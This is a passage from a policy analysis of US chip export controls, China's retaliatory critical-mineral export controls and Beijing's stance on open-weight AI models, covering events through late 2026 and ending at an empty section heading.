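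BIS has restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips through controls on the hardware. Under the rule of 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export, resell or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS now also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on.

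The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits. The rule restricts where Chinese companies can train and run their own models. Like other limits on chips, it does not count as event L in the forecast question.

### How much computing power China has

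Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years. It also finds that their share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any of the largest American cloud companies.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure because it counts chips that Chinese companies use as well as those they own. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. Most of that total comes from domestic chips and chips rented through the cloud. If that is right, the November rule targets one of Chinese developers' two largest sources of computing power.

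Data centres in Asia have been sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent within weeks of the end of October, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Other factors could have moved the price, but the search for replacements suggests that these data centres had more than a few Chinese customers.

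Smuggling is harder to measure. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That would be several thousand chips, far fewer than ChinaTalk's total. Overseas subsidiaries may have mattered far more. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If even half of those chips were real and were current models, the gap in enforcement between May 2025 and May 2026 gave Chinese companies more computing power than most smuggling cases combined.

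### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became the standard example of Chinese success under the controls. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. To get around the slow links between chips, its engineers adopted a mixture-of-experts design and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing traffic between chips.

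DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which was inferior to the H100 in only one respect. It calculated as fast, and Nvidia could lawfully sell it in China for a year. Opponents of the controls took V3 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the American leaders with inferior hardware. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was flawed because it did not cover the H800, but weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could have done if it had. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's comes to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the level at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence to serve Chinese customers.

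DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

### Slower, or more self-sufficient?

The evidence that controls sped up China's self-sufficiency comes mostly from chip sales. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips and pushed Nvidia's share of the Chinese market below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Forkast now puts that share at 8 percent. Huawei expected its AI chip sales to grow by at least 60 percent in 2026, to about $12 billion, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which cites the Financial Times.

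Some of this is the result of China's own policy. Beijing had been subsidising chipmaking since well before 2022, and it has lately kept American chips out itself. In May 2026 the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but according to Forkast the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. Officials seem to have put a protected market for Huawei ahead of getting as much computing power as possible, and accepted some delay to the country's AI developers. The American controls had given them a good argument for this, because a supplier that had cut China off twice might do so again.

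Unit sales also overstate the strength of China's domestic chip industry, because its chips are less powerful than foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's Unified Bus, which connects its chips in large systems, has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent, though the gap is closing. Tom's Hardware puts China's overall lag in data-centre chips at five to ten years. That looks too long for the chips themselves, but Chinese factories also struggle to make them in quantity without the foreign tools and memory that the 2024 rule covers.

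The controls probably left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would have had, and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. For AI developers, the shortage of computing power has mattered more so far. It has hindered them but not stopped them, since by the most favourable measure the best Chinese open-weight models remain about three months behind American closed ones.

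American companies' losses came late. Nvidia's revenue from China rose from about $6 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $17 billion two years later, because it kept designing chips that the rules allowed. The licence requirement for its H20 chip then led to a $4.5 billion write-down in a single quarter. Nvidia's research spending rose by about three quarters over the same two years, thanks to demand elsewhere, despite the common worry that lost sales mean less research. Makers of chipmaking equipment are at greater risk because they face foreign rivals. A report in the Republic of Agora (2024) describes how toolmakers in third countries used America's unilateral controls to win Chinese customers, much as foreign programmers gained from the encryption rules of the 1990s.

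### Why scarce chips might favour open release

Training an AI model takes a large number of chips for a few months, while the number needed to serve it grows with the number of users. A Chinese company with a good model and too few chips can't serve the whole world, but it can publish the weights and let others run the model on their own hardware, including American cloud companies, which can buy Nvidia chips without export restrictions.

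Publishing normally costs a developer sales, because customers can go elsewhere. Scarcity reduces that cost. Suppose D users want the model and the company has enough chips to serve C of them. If it publishes the weights, a share s of the users will move to other providers. The company still sells everything it can produce as long as

D(1 − s) ≥ C.

If a company has ten million would-be users but only enough chips to serve two million, up to 80 percent of those users can leave before it loses any sales. A company with enough chips for all ten million loses sales as soon as anyone leaves. The main weakness of this calculation is that it leaves out prices. Competition from other providers of the same model may force the company to charge its remaining customers less.

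After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, the company stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts for almost three weeks because its servers were full. By then, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds, reaching users DeepSeek could not have reached alone. The overload cannot explain DeepSeek's decision to publish R1, because the company published it before the rush began, but an expectation of overload might.

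Other cases don't fit the theory that chip shortages lead developers to release their models' weights. American developers also ran short of chips in 2025, but they capped usage, raised prices and kept their best models closed. Meta had plenty of chips when it published its Llama models. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai released the weights of GLM-130B, one of the largest open models of its day. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed its openness to its culture and its wish to attract talent. Alibaba, which has its own cloud and more chips than most Chinese developers, has kept some of its best models closed. This fits the theory, but a company with many paying customers would do that anyway.

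A chip shortage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for open release. It is probably the deciding factor for companies that already have other reasons to publish, especially small developers with foreign ambitions, such as Moonshot.

A Chinese company without enough chips to serve foreign users itself gains little from the exception for apps and programming interfaces in China's draft of October 2026. If MOFCOM began refusing licences to publish weights, the company would lose its main way of reaching users abroad. American chip controls therefore make a Chinese restriction more harmful to Chinese companies, which would have good reason to lobby against it.

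### A study of copying on GitHub

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure the link between chip controls and the openness of Chinese AI. It argues that limits on chips raise the value of models that people can run, adapt and improve locally, and that Chinese AI became more open partly as a result.

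Their main test uses forks on GitHub, which are copies programmers make of other people's code projects to work on them. Jin and colleagues counted forks per project per week in the five weeks before and the five weeks after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared Chinese with American activity, and language-model projects with other projects. After the events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork of each project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest around the export controls.

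The comparison is sensible because it should cancel out anything that affected programmers everywhere, or Chinese programmers' interest in all kinds of software. But the researchers used an unreliable method to assign forks to countries, counting those up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use universal time. If the researchers kept it, the "Chinese" group covers three quarters of the day, including working hours in India and Europe and the morning on America's east coast.

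The baseline is also a problem, because each event's figures are relative to the single week before it. If that means the seven days before 7 October 2022, the baseline overlaps with China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were away, and their return to normal work would look like a response to the controls. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because the week before the December 2024 rule included Thanksgiving, which would have lowered the American baseline.

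Other events affected only Chinese interest in language models. For example, DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, within the five-week window after the December controls. The programmers who rushed to copy related projects were responding to an open release rather than causing one.

Even a perfect version of this test would not settle whether chip controls led companies to publish weights, because forks reflect what users copy, not what developers decide to release. Jin and colleagues accordingly describe the patterns as "consistent with" their explanation. They also show that Chinese-origin open models multiplied after 2022, but so did open models elsewhere, and ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gave all developers a new reason to build them.

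The evidence on research topics is more useful for the substitution story. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers overtook Americans in the number of papers on getting more out of limited computing power, such as by compressing models or running them on small devices. But China's total output of AI papers was also growing faster, so some of this lead would have appeared without the controls.

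A better test would compare individual companies to see whether those that lost the most chips became the most open. The November 2026 rule will make this possible because it affects developers that rent chips abroad much more than those with their own domestic chips. If scarcity drives openness, the renters should publish a larger share of their best models in 2027 than the others.

### Fewer models to publish

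The same rule could also leave the renters with fewer models to publish. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One of the sources blamed better American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

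Companies may find ways around some of these limits, as DeepSeek did with the H800. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The sources may also be biased, since Chinese companies that want the rule softened and American officials who want to show that it works both gain from describing the damage to foreign reporters.

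Still, longer intervals between releases would matter a good deal, because the best open model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier at release, by Raschka's measure. If each new model arrived equally far behind and nobody else published anything better, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months and about eight months with a release every year. These are upper limits because other Chinese developers will fill some of the gap, but they are close to the figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

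Chip controls thus make each Chinese model more likely to be open but leave fewer good models to open. The first effect depends on companies' choices and may be modest. The second follows directly from having fewer chips and will probably be larger in 2027 if the November rule holds.

US chip controls will make a Chinese restriction on open-weight models harder to detect, because a company that Beijing had quietly told to withhold its weights could plausibly blame a chip shortage.

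## China's export controls on critical minerals, 2023–2026

Between July 2023 and October 2025, China announced export controls on about twenty metals and minerals that foreign factories need for chips, magnets, batteries and weapons. Most of the announcements came within days of a new American restriction on Chinese trade or technology. They are a clear example of China answering US controls with its own, and Beijing might one day restrict model weights in the same way.

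China has this power because it refines most of the world's supply. It makes about 99 percent of primary gallium, a metal used in fast chips, and processes 90 percent of rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this position to a strategy that Chinese leaders have followed gradually since Deng Xiaoping. The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, which lets MOFCOM require a licence for exports of listed items on security grounds.

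### The delays between measures

Most of the dates below come from *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a Swedish study that also tracked shipments and prices. The delays run from one announcement to the next, except in the last row, where the delay starts on the day the US rule took effect.

| US measure | Chinese measure | Days | MOFCOM's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
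| 7 October 2022: controls on chips and chipmaking tools | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 269 | National security |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip controls | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 | National security |
| None close in time | 15 August 2024: licences for antimony | – | National security, non-proliferation |
| 2 December 2024: controls on memory and more tools | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | 1 | National security |
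| 1 February 2025: order for an extra 10 percent tariff from 4 February | 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | 3 | National security, non-proliferation |
| 2 April 2025: "reciprocal" tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | 2 | National security, non-proliferation |
| 29 September 2025: 50 percent ownership rule | 9 October 2025: controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | 10 | Diversion to foreign militaries, and the US rule |
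| 19 November 2026: licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | 24 November 2026: longer suspension of the December 2024 ban | 5 | – |

The gallium delay is 269 days if measured from the American rule but only three if measured from a Dutch one. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) announced a licensing rule for such machines on 30 June 2023. The Dutch minister had told parliament about the rule in March, so Beijing had almost four months to prepare.

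MOFCOM said its gallium and germanium controls did not target anyone, but customs data support a link to the United States and the Netherlands. Exports of both metals to those two countries stopped when licensing began in August 2023 and had not resumed by October 2025. Japan and Germany received shipments after a pause of about two months. A former vice minister of commerce was more open, telling the China Daily, "This is just the beginning of China's countermeasures", as LexBlog reported.

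The gallium rule formally required case-by-case licences, but it worked as a ban for two countries. The ministry that administered it would also issue the automatic licences for model weights proposed in China's October 2026 draft, so its licensing decisions will be better evidence of how restrictive those controls are than the wording of the rule.

In December 2024 China formally banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States, including shipments through third countries. It had already shipped none there that year, according to Fortune (2024). Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* described China's earlier response as "measured and relatively restrained" and treated the ban as a clear break from it. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* called the ban the first time that China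 had used mineral controls as a direct response to technology restrictions. Wachtmeister dates the first such response to 2023, and the halt in shipments before the ban favours his reading.

In 2025 China also began using mineral export controls to retaliate against tariffs. The February and April controls were unrelated to chips, and the April ones affected far more companies because rare earth magnets are used in cars, wind turbines and electronics.

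### American rules in Chinese law

China has copied two American export control rules that apply to products made abroad. Under the American rules, such a product can need a US licence if it contains enough controlled American material, or if its maker used controlled American technology.

The State Council issued export control regulations for dual-use items on 19 October 2024, and they took effect that December. Article 49 says that the Ministry of Commerce "may require" foreign companies to follow Chinese controls on products made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) points out that "may" gives the government legal authority without obliging it to act. The government first used the article in Announcement 61 of 9 October 2025.

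Announcement 61 required a Chinese licence for foreign-made products if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A magnet assembly worth $2,000 would need a licence if it contained $2 worth of them. The usual American threshold is 25 percent, or $500 for the same part, although it falls to 10 percent in some cases and to zero for some chip-related exports to China. The announcement also covered magnets and other listed rare earth products made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology. The United States has had a rule of this kind since 1959 and used it against Huawei in 2020.

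MOFCOM borrowed the third rule from BIS, which had introduced it ten days earlier. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions of its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need special licences, to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The number of Chinese companies under restriction rose from about 1,100 to many thousands. MOFCOM's announcement denied licences in principle to companies on its own lists and to subsidiaries at least half owned by them.

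Announcement 61 required individual review of exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs (2025) found these descriptions almost identical to the core of the American chip controls. China had therefore written a control that covered foreign AI development a year before it drafted one for its own models.

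Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether this was escalation. Cui Fan, a trade law professor who advises MOFCOM, made the Chinese case in a post that Geopolitechs translated in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. He counted 82 entities and about 900 items on China's control lists, against more than 1,100 mainland Chinese entities and 3,000 items on the US lists. Cui also quotes an American critic, who said a US equivalent of China's rare earth rule would require a licence for every sale of a chip made with American technology anywhere in the world. The critic's argument is stronger, because the length of a list is a poor measure of how much trade it affects, and the rare earth rule applied to buyers in every country.

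### The truce and its extension

The October controls on rare earth technology applied at once. Most of the others were due to take effect on 8 November, and those on foreign-made products on 1 December, which left time for Presidents Trump and Xi to meet at the end of October. The day after the announcement, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), and threatened to cancel the meeting. They still met on 30 October in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a one-year truce.

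The United States suspended its 50 percent rule for a year and China suspended the controls of 9 October. China also suspended its 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. Pillsbury (2025) called the arrangement "a conditional pause, not a full rollback". China kept its ban on dual-use exports to the US military and its licence requirements for the metals it listed in February and April 2025.

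Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. On 9 November, China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to the same date. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension of the 2024 ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

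The truce has not settled much. The presidents made no headway on minerals when they met in September 2026, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. In early November, American officials told China's vice premier that Beijing must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), reprinted from Voice of America, reports that Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods the day after China's second extension.

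China kept to the truce despite some American technology restrictions. Its suspensions of export controls stayed in place in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and China extended one of them five days after the new American rule on data centres took effect. Beijing evidently cared more about the trade talks than about matching each restriction.

### Shipments, prices and American policy

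Wachtmeister compared China's average monthly exports before and after each control, leaving out the first few months of disruption, and recorded the highest price each mineral then reached in Europe.

| Mineral | Change in China's exports | Peak rise in European price |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | −66% | 365% |
| Germanium, worked metal | −60% | 400% |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | 437% |
| Dysprosium oxide (a rare earth) | −29% | 289% |
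| Natural graphite | +2% | 15% |
| Rare earth magnets | +25% | no comparable figure |

The worst shortages were in small markets that China dominates. Graphite has a larger market and more suppliers, and weak demand for electric cars kept its price down. The price figures are peaks, so they overstate what a typical buyer paid, and some of the increase came from Western companies stockpiling. Antimony prices in China were also rising before the controls. Even so, the price of gallium rose much less in China than in Europe, which gave Chinese manufacturers an advantage over foreign ones.

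The magnet controls had the largest political effect, although their effect on trade was brief. Exports fell by 73 percent in May 2025, the month after the controls began, and recovered by July. The United States responded by stopping sales of chip design software to China. At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to review licence applications and the United States agreed to remove several of its restrictions. Washington lifted the software ban on 3 July. Cui thinks this was probably the first time the United States had bargained over export controls, which it had previously treated as a security matter outside trade talks.

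Mineral controls therefore won China some relief, but only from recent American restrictions. Washington dropped the software ban and suspended the 50 percent rule, each within weeks. It kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and added the data centre rule in November 2026. China's controls also gave the United States and its allies a reason to find other suppliers. Wachtmeister expects new mines, refineries and recycling to take time, which leaves China with considerable leverage in the meantime.

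### How much the timing proves

A rough calculation suggests that the short delays are not a coincidence, even though Washington restricts trade with China often. In 2023 and 2024, China announced four major mineral controls and the United States announced two major chip rules. If Beijing had picked its dates at random, each announcement would have had about a 1.1 percent chance (8 days in 731) of falling on the day of an American rule or within the next three days. Two of the four did, and the chance of at least two doing so is about 1 in 1,400. If Washington had also announced ten other measures of equal weight in those years, that chance would rise to only about 2 percent.

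The calculation does not work for October 2025. By Cui's count, the United States had introduced around 20 measures against China since the trade talks in Madrid in mid-September, so Chinese controls announced on almost any date would have closely followed one of them. The 2023 graphite controls came three days after an American chip rule, but Wachtmeister suggests they may also have been a warning to Europe, which was investigating Chinese subsidies for electric cars.

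The timing also does not show who had the idea first. After the October 2025 announcements, a senior US official told the Financial Times that China had used the 50 percent rule as an "excuse", arguing that nobody could have designed such a complex system in two weeks. Cui conceded that China had prepared the system earlier. In 2019 the Communist Party had called for laws that reach beyond China's borders, and the law of 2020 and the regulations of 2024 followed. The Chinese commentator Ren Yi compared the system to infrastructure that a state builds in advance and would prefer not to use.

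Trivium China also saw the preparation. In November 2023 it noticed that MOFCOM had started to require reports on all rare earth exports, and in February 2024 it named antimony as a likely target, six months before the control. No American rule prompted the antimony control so directly. Some controls move even more slowly through the bureaucracy. On 2 January 2025 MOFCOM proposed limits on exporting battery and gallium extraction technology, and it adopted them on 15 July (Geopolitechs, 2025, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). These limits are in the catalogue that the October 2026 draft on AI would amend. If that revision took as long, it would be final in late April 2027.

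American measures seem to have often determined when China used controls it had already prepared, and sometimes whether it used them at all. The truce is better evidence of this than the delays. China suspended its October 2025 controls in exchange for the United States suspending the 50 percent rule, and both suspensions now expire on the same day. China would have been less willing to trade these controls away if it had wanted them purely for its own security.

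According to Wachtmeister, China also wants to maintain its lead in mineral processing, keep more of the manufacturing at home and slow Western rearmament. Exports of raw gallium fell by 66 percent while exports of worked gallium products fell by only 4 percent, which fits the aim of keeping manufacturing at home. The controls that China refused to suspend, such as the April 2025 licences, probably serve these aims better than the ones it suspended as part of a deal.

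### Why withholding weights would work differently

When China stopped licensing gallium exports to American buyers, those buyers had to use up their stocks, recycle scrap or pay several times the old price. A Chinese ban on new open-weight releases would hurt foreign users only gradually, because downloaded weights, unlike minerals, are not used up. Those users could also switch to an American open model, whereas a new refinery takes years to build.

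Restrictions also affect the two kinds of exporter differently. Exports of Chinese antimony oxides fell by 80 percent, but the average price rose by 116 percent, so sellers lost only a little over half of their revenue. A developer that gives its weights away can't offset its losses by raising a price. It could sell access to the model instead if it had enough chips, but it would lose the foreign programmers and companies that build on its models, and much of its influence over what the rest of the world uses.

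China could also choose which countries received minerals. It cut off the United States and the Netherlands but kept supplying Japan, which limited the damage to its own trade. Through licensing, MOFCOM learned who the buyers were and what they were making, information that public downloads of open-weight models don't provide.

If Washington cut Chinese users off from a frontier model this winter, Beijing could respond more easily by letting its mineral export controls resume than by withholding model weights. The suspensions of those controls expire on 10 and 27 January 2027, and the controls would then come back into force without a new decision by MOFCOM.

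## Why China has supported open-weight releases

Chinese officials have encouraged open-source AI since 2017, so restricting open weights would mean giving up some of the benefits they wanted from it. Companies also publish weights for their own reasons, and some have stopped doing so. The chance of a restriction depends partly on how much the state would lose and partly on how many open releases would be left to restrict.

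### Open source in Chinese policy since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, called for "open source and openness" in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The drafters wanted universities, companies and government to pool software and results. They can't have had today's open-weight models in mind, as Webster points out, because Google researchers had published the paper behind current language models only weeks earlier. China had also used open software to replace foreign products. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a government-funded project, Red Flag Linux, to replace Microsoft Windows, as Luong (2026) recounts in *Two Loops*.

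In July 2023 the government issued its main rules for generative AI services. They commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Xi Jinping had paired the two in 2014, when he called development "the foundation of security". The rules cover services offered to the public in China. A company that puts a chatbot online there has to meet censorship requirements, but uploading a model's weights to a website is not in itself such a service.

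Abroad, China used openness to contrast itself with the United States. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 encouraged open-source AI and criticized countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Geopolitechs published in English, describes AI as a potential "international public good" that should also be "safe, reliable, controllable, and equitable".

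A month later the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It prioritises open-source ecosystems and, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, encourages academic institutions to consider open-source work alongside publications when they measure performance. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also includes open-source AI ecosystems, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 best language models. In Euclera's English translation, the plan's research priorities for AI are chips, basic software, model design, interpretability, data governance and security.

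In these documents, the government promised to support an open-source ecosystem, but not to let companies publish any model they liked. Such an ecosystem could survive a limit on the ten strongest models. The government also gave open-weight developers little money directly. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before its V3 model made it famous. Beijing would therefore have to forbid open releases to stop them, because withdrawing its support wouldn't be enough.

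### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had attended in person. In the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said AI must be "secure and controllable" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He ended by calling for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

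Analysts disagreed about the significance of the line on open source. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) took it as a sign that China would not abandon open source, although Xi ranked stability ahead of near-term gains. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, thought Xi had only restated existing policy. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if the matter were settled, because open models are China's best selling point abroad. He also noted that Xi closed with an old saying about wise people adapting to change. The phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous, since Chinese officials use it both for the state losing control of an industry and for people losing control of a machine.

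Webster concluded that the government had "not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance". Later events support this reading better than the others. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). In October MOFCOM drafted controls on models of that class but promised automatic licences for publishing them.

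The sentence on open source is weak evidence by itself, and leaving it out would have been more informative. Officials had used the phrase for nine years and would probably have used it again even if they were planning limits.

Public support continued after the draft appeared. Six days later, the Chinese company iFlytek published a 293-billion-parameter model built on domestic chips (Zhang, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, 2026). On 27 November, the Communist Party's main newspaper praised Moonshot for releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world (People's Daily Online, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

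### What the state gains

Open release has put Chinese technology into products around the world. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Singapore's national AI programme built a language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen may also buy more from Chinese cloud companies and think better of China.

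Open models help China present itself to developing countries as the generous power. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in the city. Later that month, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presented the models as a way to close the "intelligence gap" for poorer nations. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects users to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with the technology. This is doubtful for open weights, because a user who can retrain a model can also remove much of what its maker built in.

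Open models are also a cheap form of aid. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but Sheehan expects less follow-through than on China's earlier Belt and Road infrastructure projects because government revenue is shrinking. Releasing model weights costs the government almost nothing because the developers have already paid for the training.

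Cheung and Wang argue that open weights serve China's national security at home. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no provider can switch it off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its provider could still stop the service. At least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to a published model, which matters because DeepSeek's founder estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

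American limits on access to closed models strengthen the security argument for open weights, both for Beijing and for any other government that relies on American services. But most of the security benefits don't require publishing the weights. A Chinese developer could give its weights to a ministry or a chipmaker under a private contract, without exporting them. If Beijing restricted publication of the strongest models, it would mainly lose foreign users, prestige and free use by small Chinese companies.

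Open models may also push down the prices that American companies can charge, which Webster thinks could appeal to leaders who want to hit back at American chip controls. Qwen3.8-Max costs about $6 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. American companies show little sign of serious damage so far. Anthropic could still charge about eight times as much as Alibaba, and Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that American companies earn far more direct revenue from their closed models. The pressure is probably greater on older and weaker American products, which have close substitutes.

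### The "Two Loops" argument

The most ambitious account of what China gains from open-weight releases is Luong's *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes two cycles that reinforce each other.

In the digital cycle, Chinese companies publish models, developers everywhere adopt and modify them, and the improvements help the companies build better models. In the other cycle, cheap open models let manufacturers use AI in more factories, warehouses and robots, which produces data that can't be collected from the internet and that improves the next models. The digital cycle also supplies the factories with small models tuned for one task. Luong argues that American chip controls slow the training of large models but barely affect the factories, whose small models need far less computing power.

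The digital cycle does exist among Chinese companies. DeepSeek built a smaller version of its R1 model on Qwen, and the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from another Qwen model. It is harder to show that people in the rest of the world contribute to the cycle. Developers receive no data from downloaded copies of their models, so they learn only from what other people choose to publish. Counts of derivatives also include compressed copies, from which the original developer learns little.

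Download numbers are also a poor measure of everyday use. Luong reports that American models received 93 percent of visits to language-model websites in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. Visit counts leave out people who run a model on their own machines, so they understate the use of open models. But some evidence of adoption is overstated. Luong repeats investor Martin Casado's rough estimate that 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. Casado later explained that he meant 80 percent of the startups that use open models, which are perhaps a quarter of all startups. That would lower the figure to about a fifth of all startups.

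The evidence for the factory cycle is thinner. One Guangdong factory improved its inspections with cameras and AI, cut repairs by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI can be useful in a factory, but not that the factory's data improved anyone's next model. Luong also reports that a founder of Z.ai described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered" in 2025. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of that year, against 28.3 percent in the United States, although its Chinese data were less complete.

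Luong may still be right about the long run, since the factory cycle would take years to show results. But the argument gives Beijing little reason to keep its strongest models open. A camera that checks circuit boards doesn't need a model with two trillion parameters. If Chinese industry benefits mainly from small models, the government could restrict the ten strongest models and lose little of this benefit.

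Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of computing power. If the shortage was the main reason, official enthusiasm could fade as Chinese chips improve.

### What companies gain and lose

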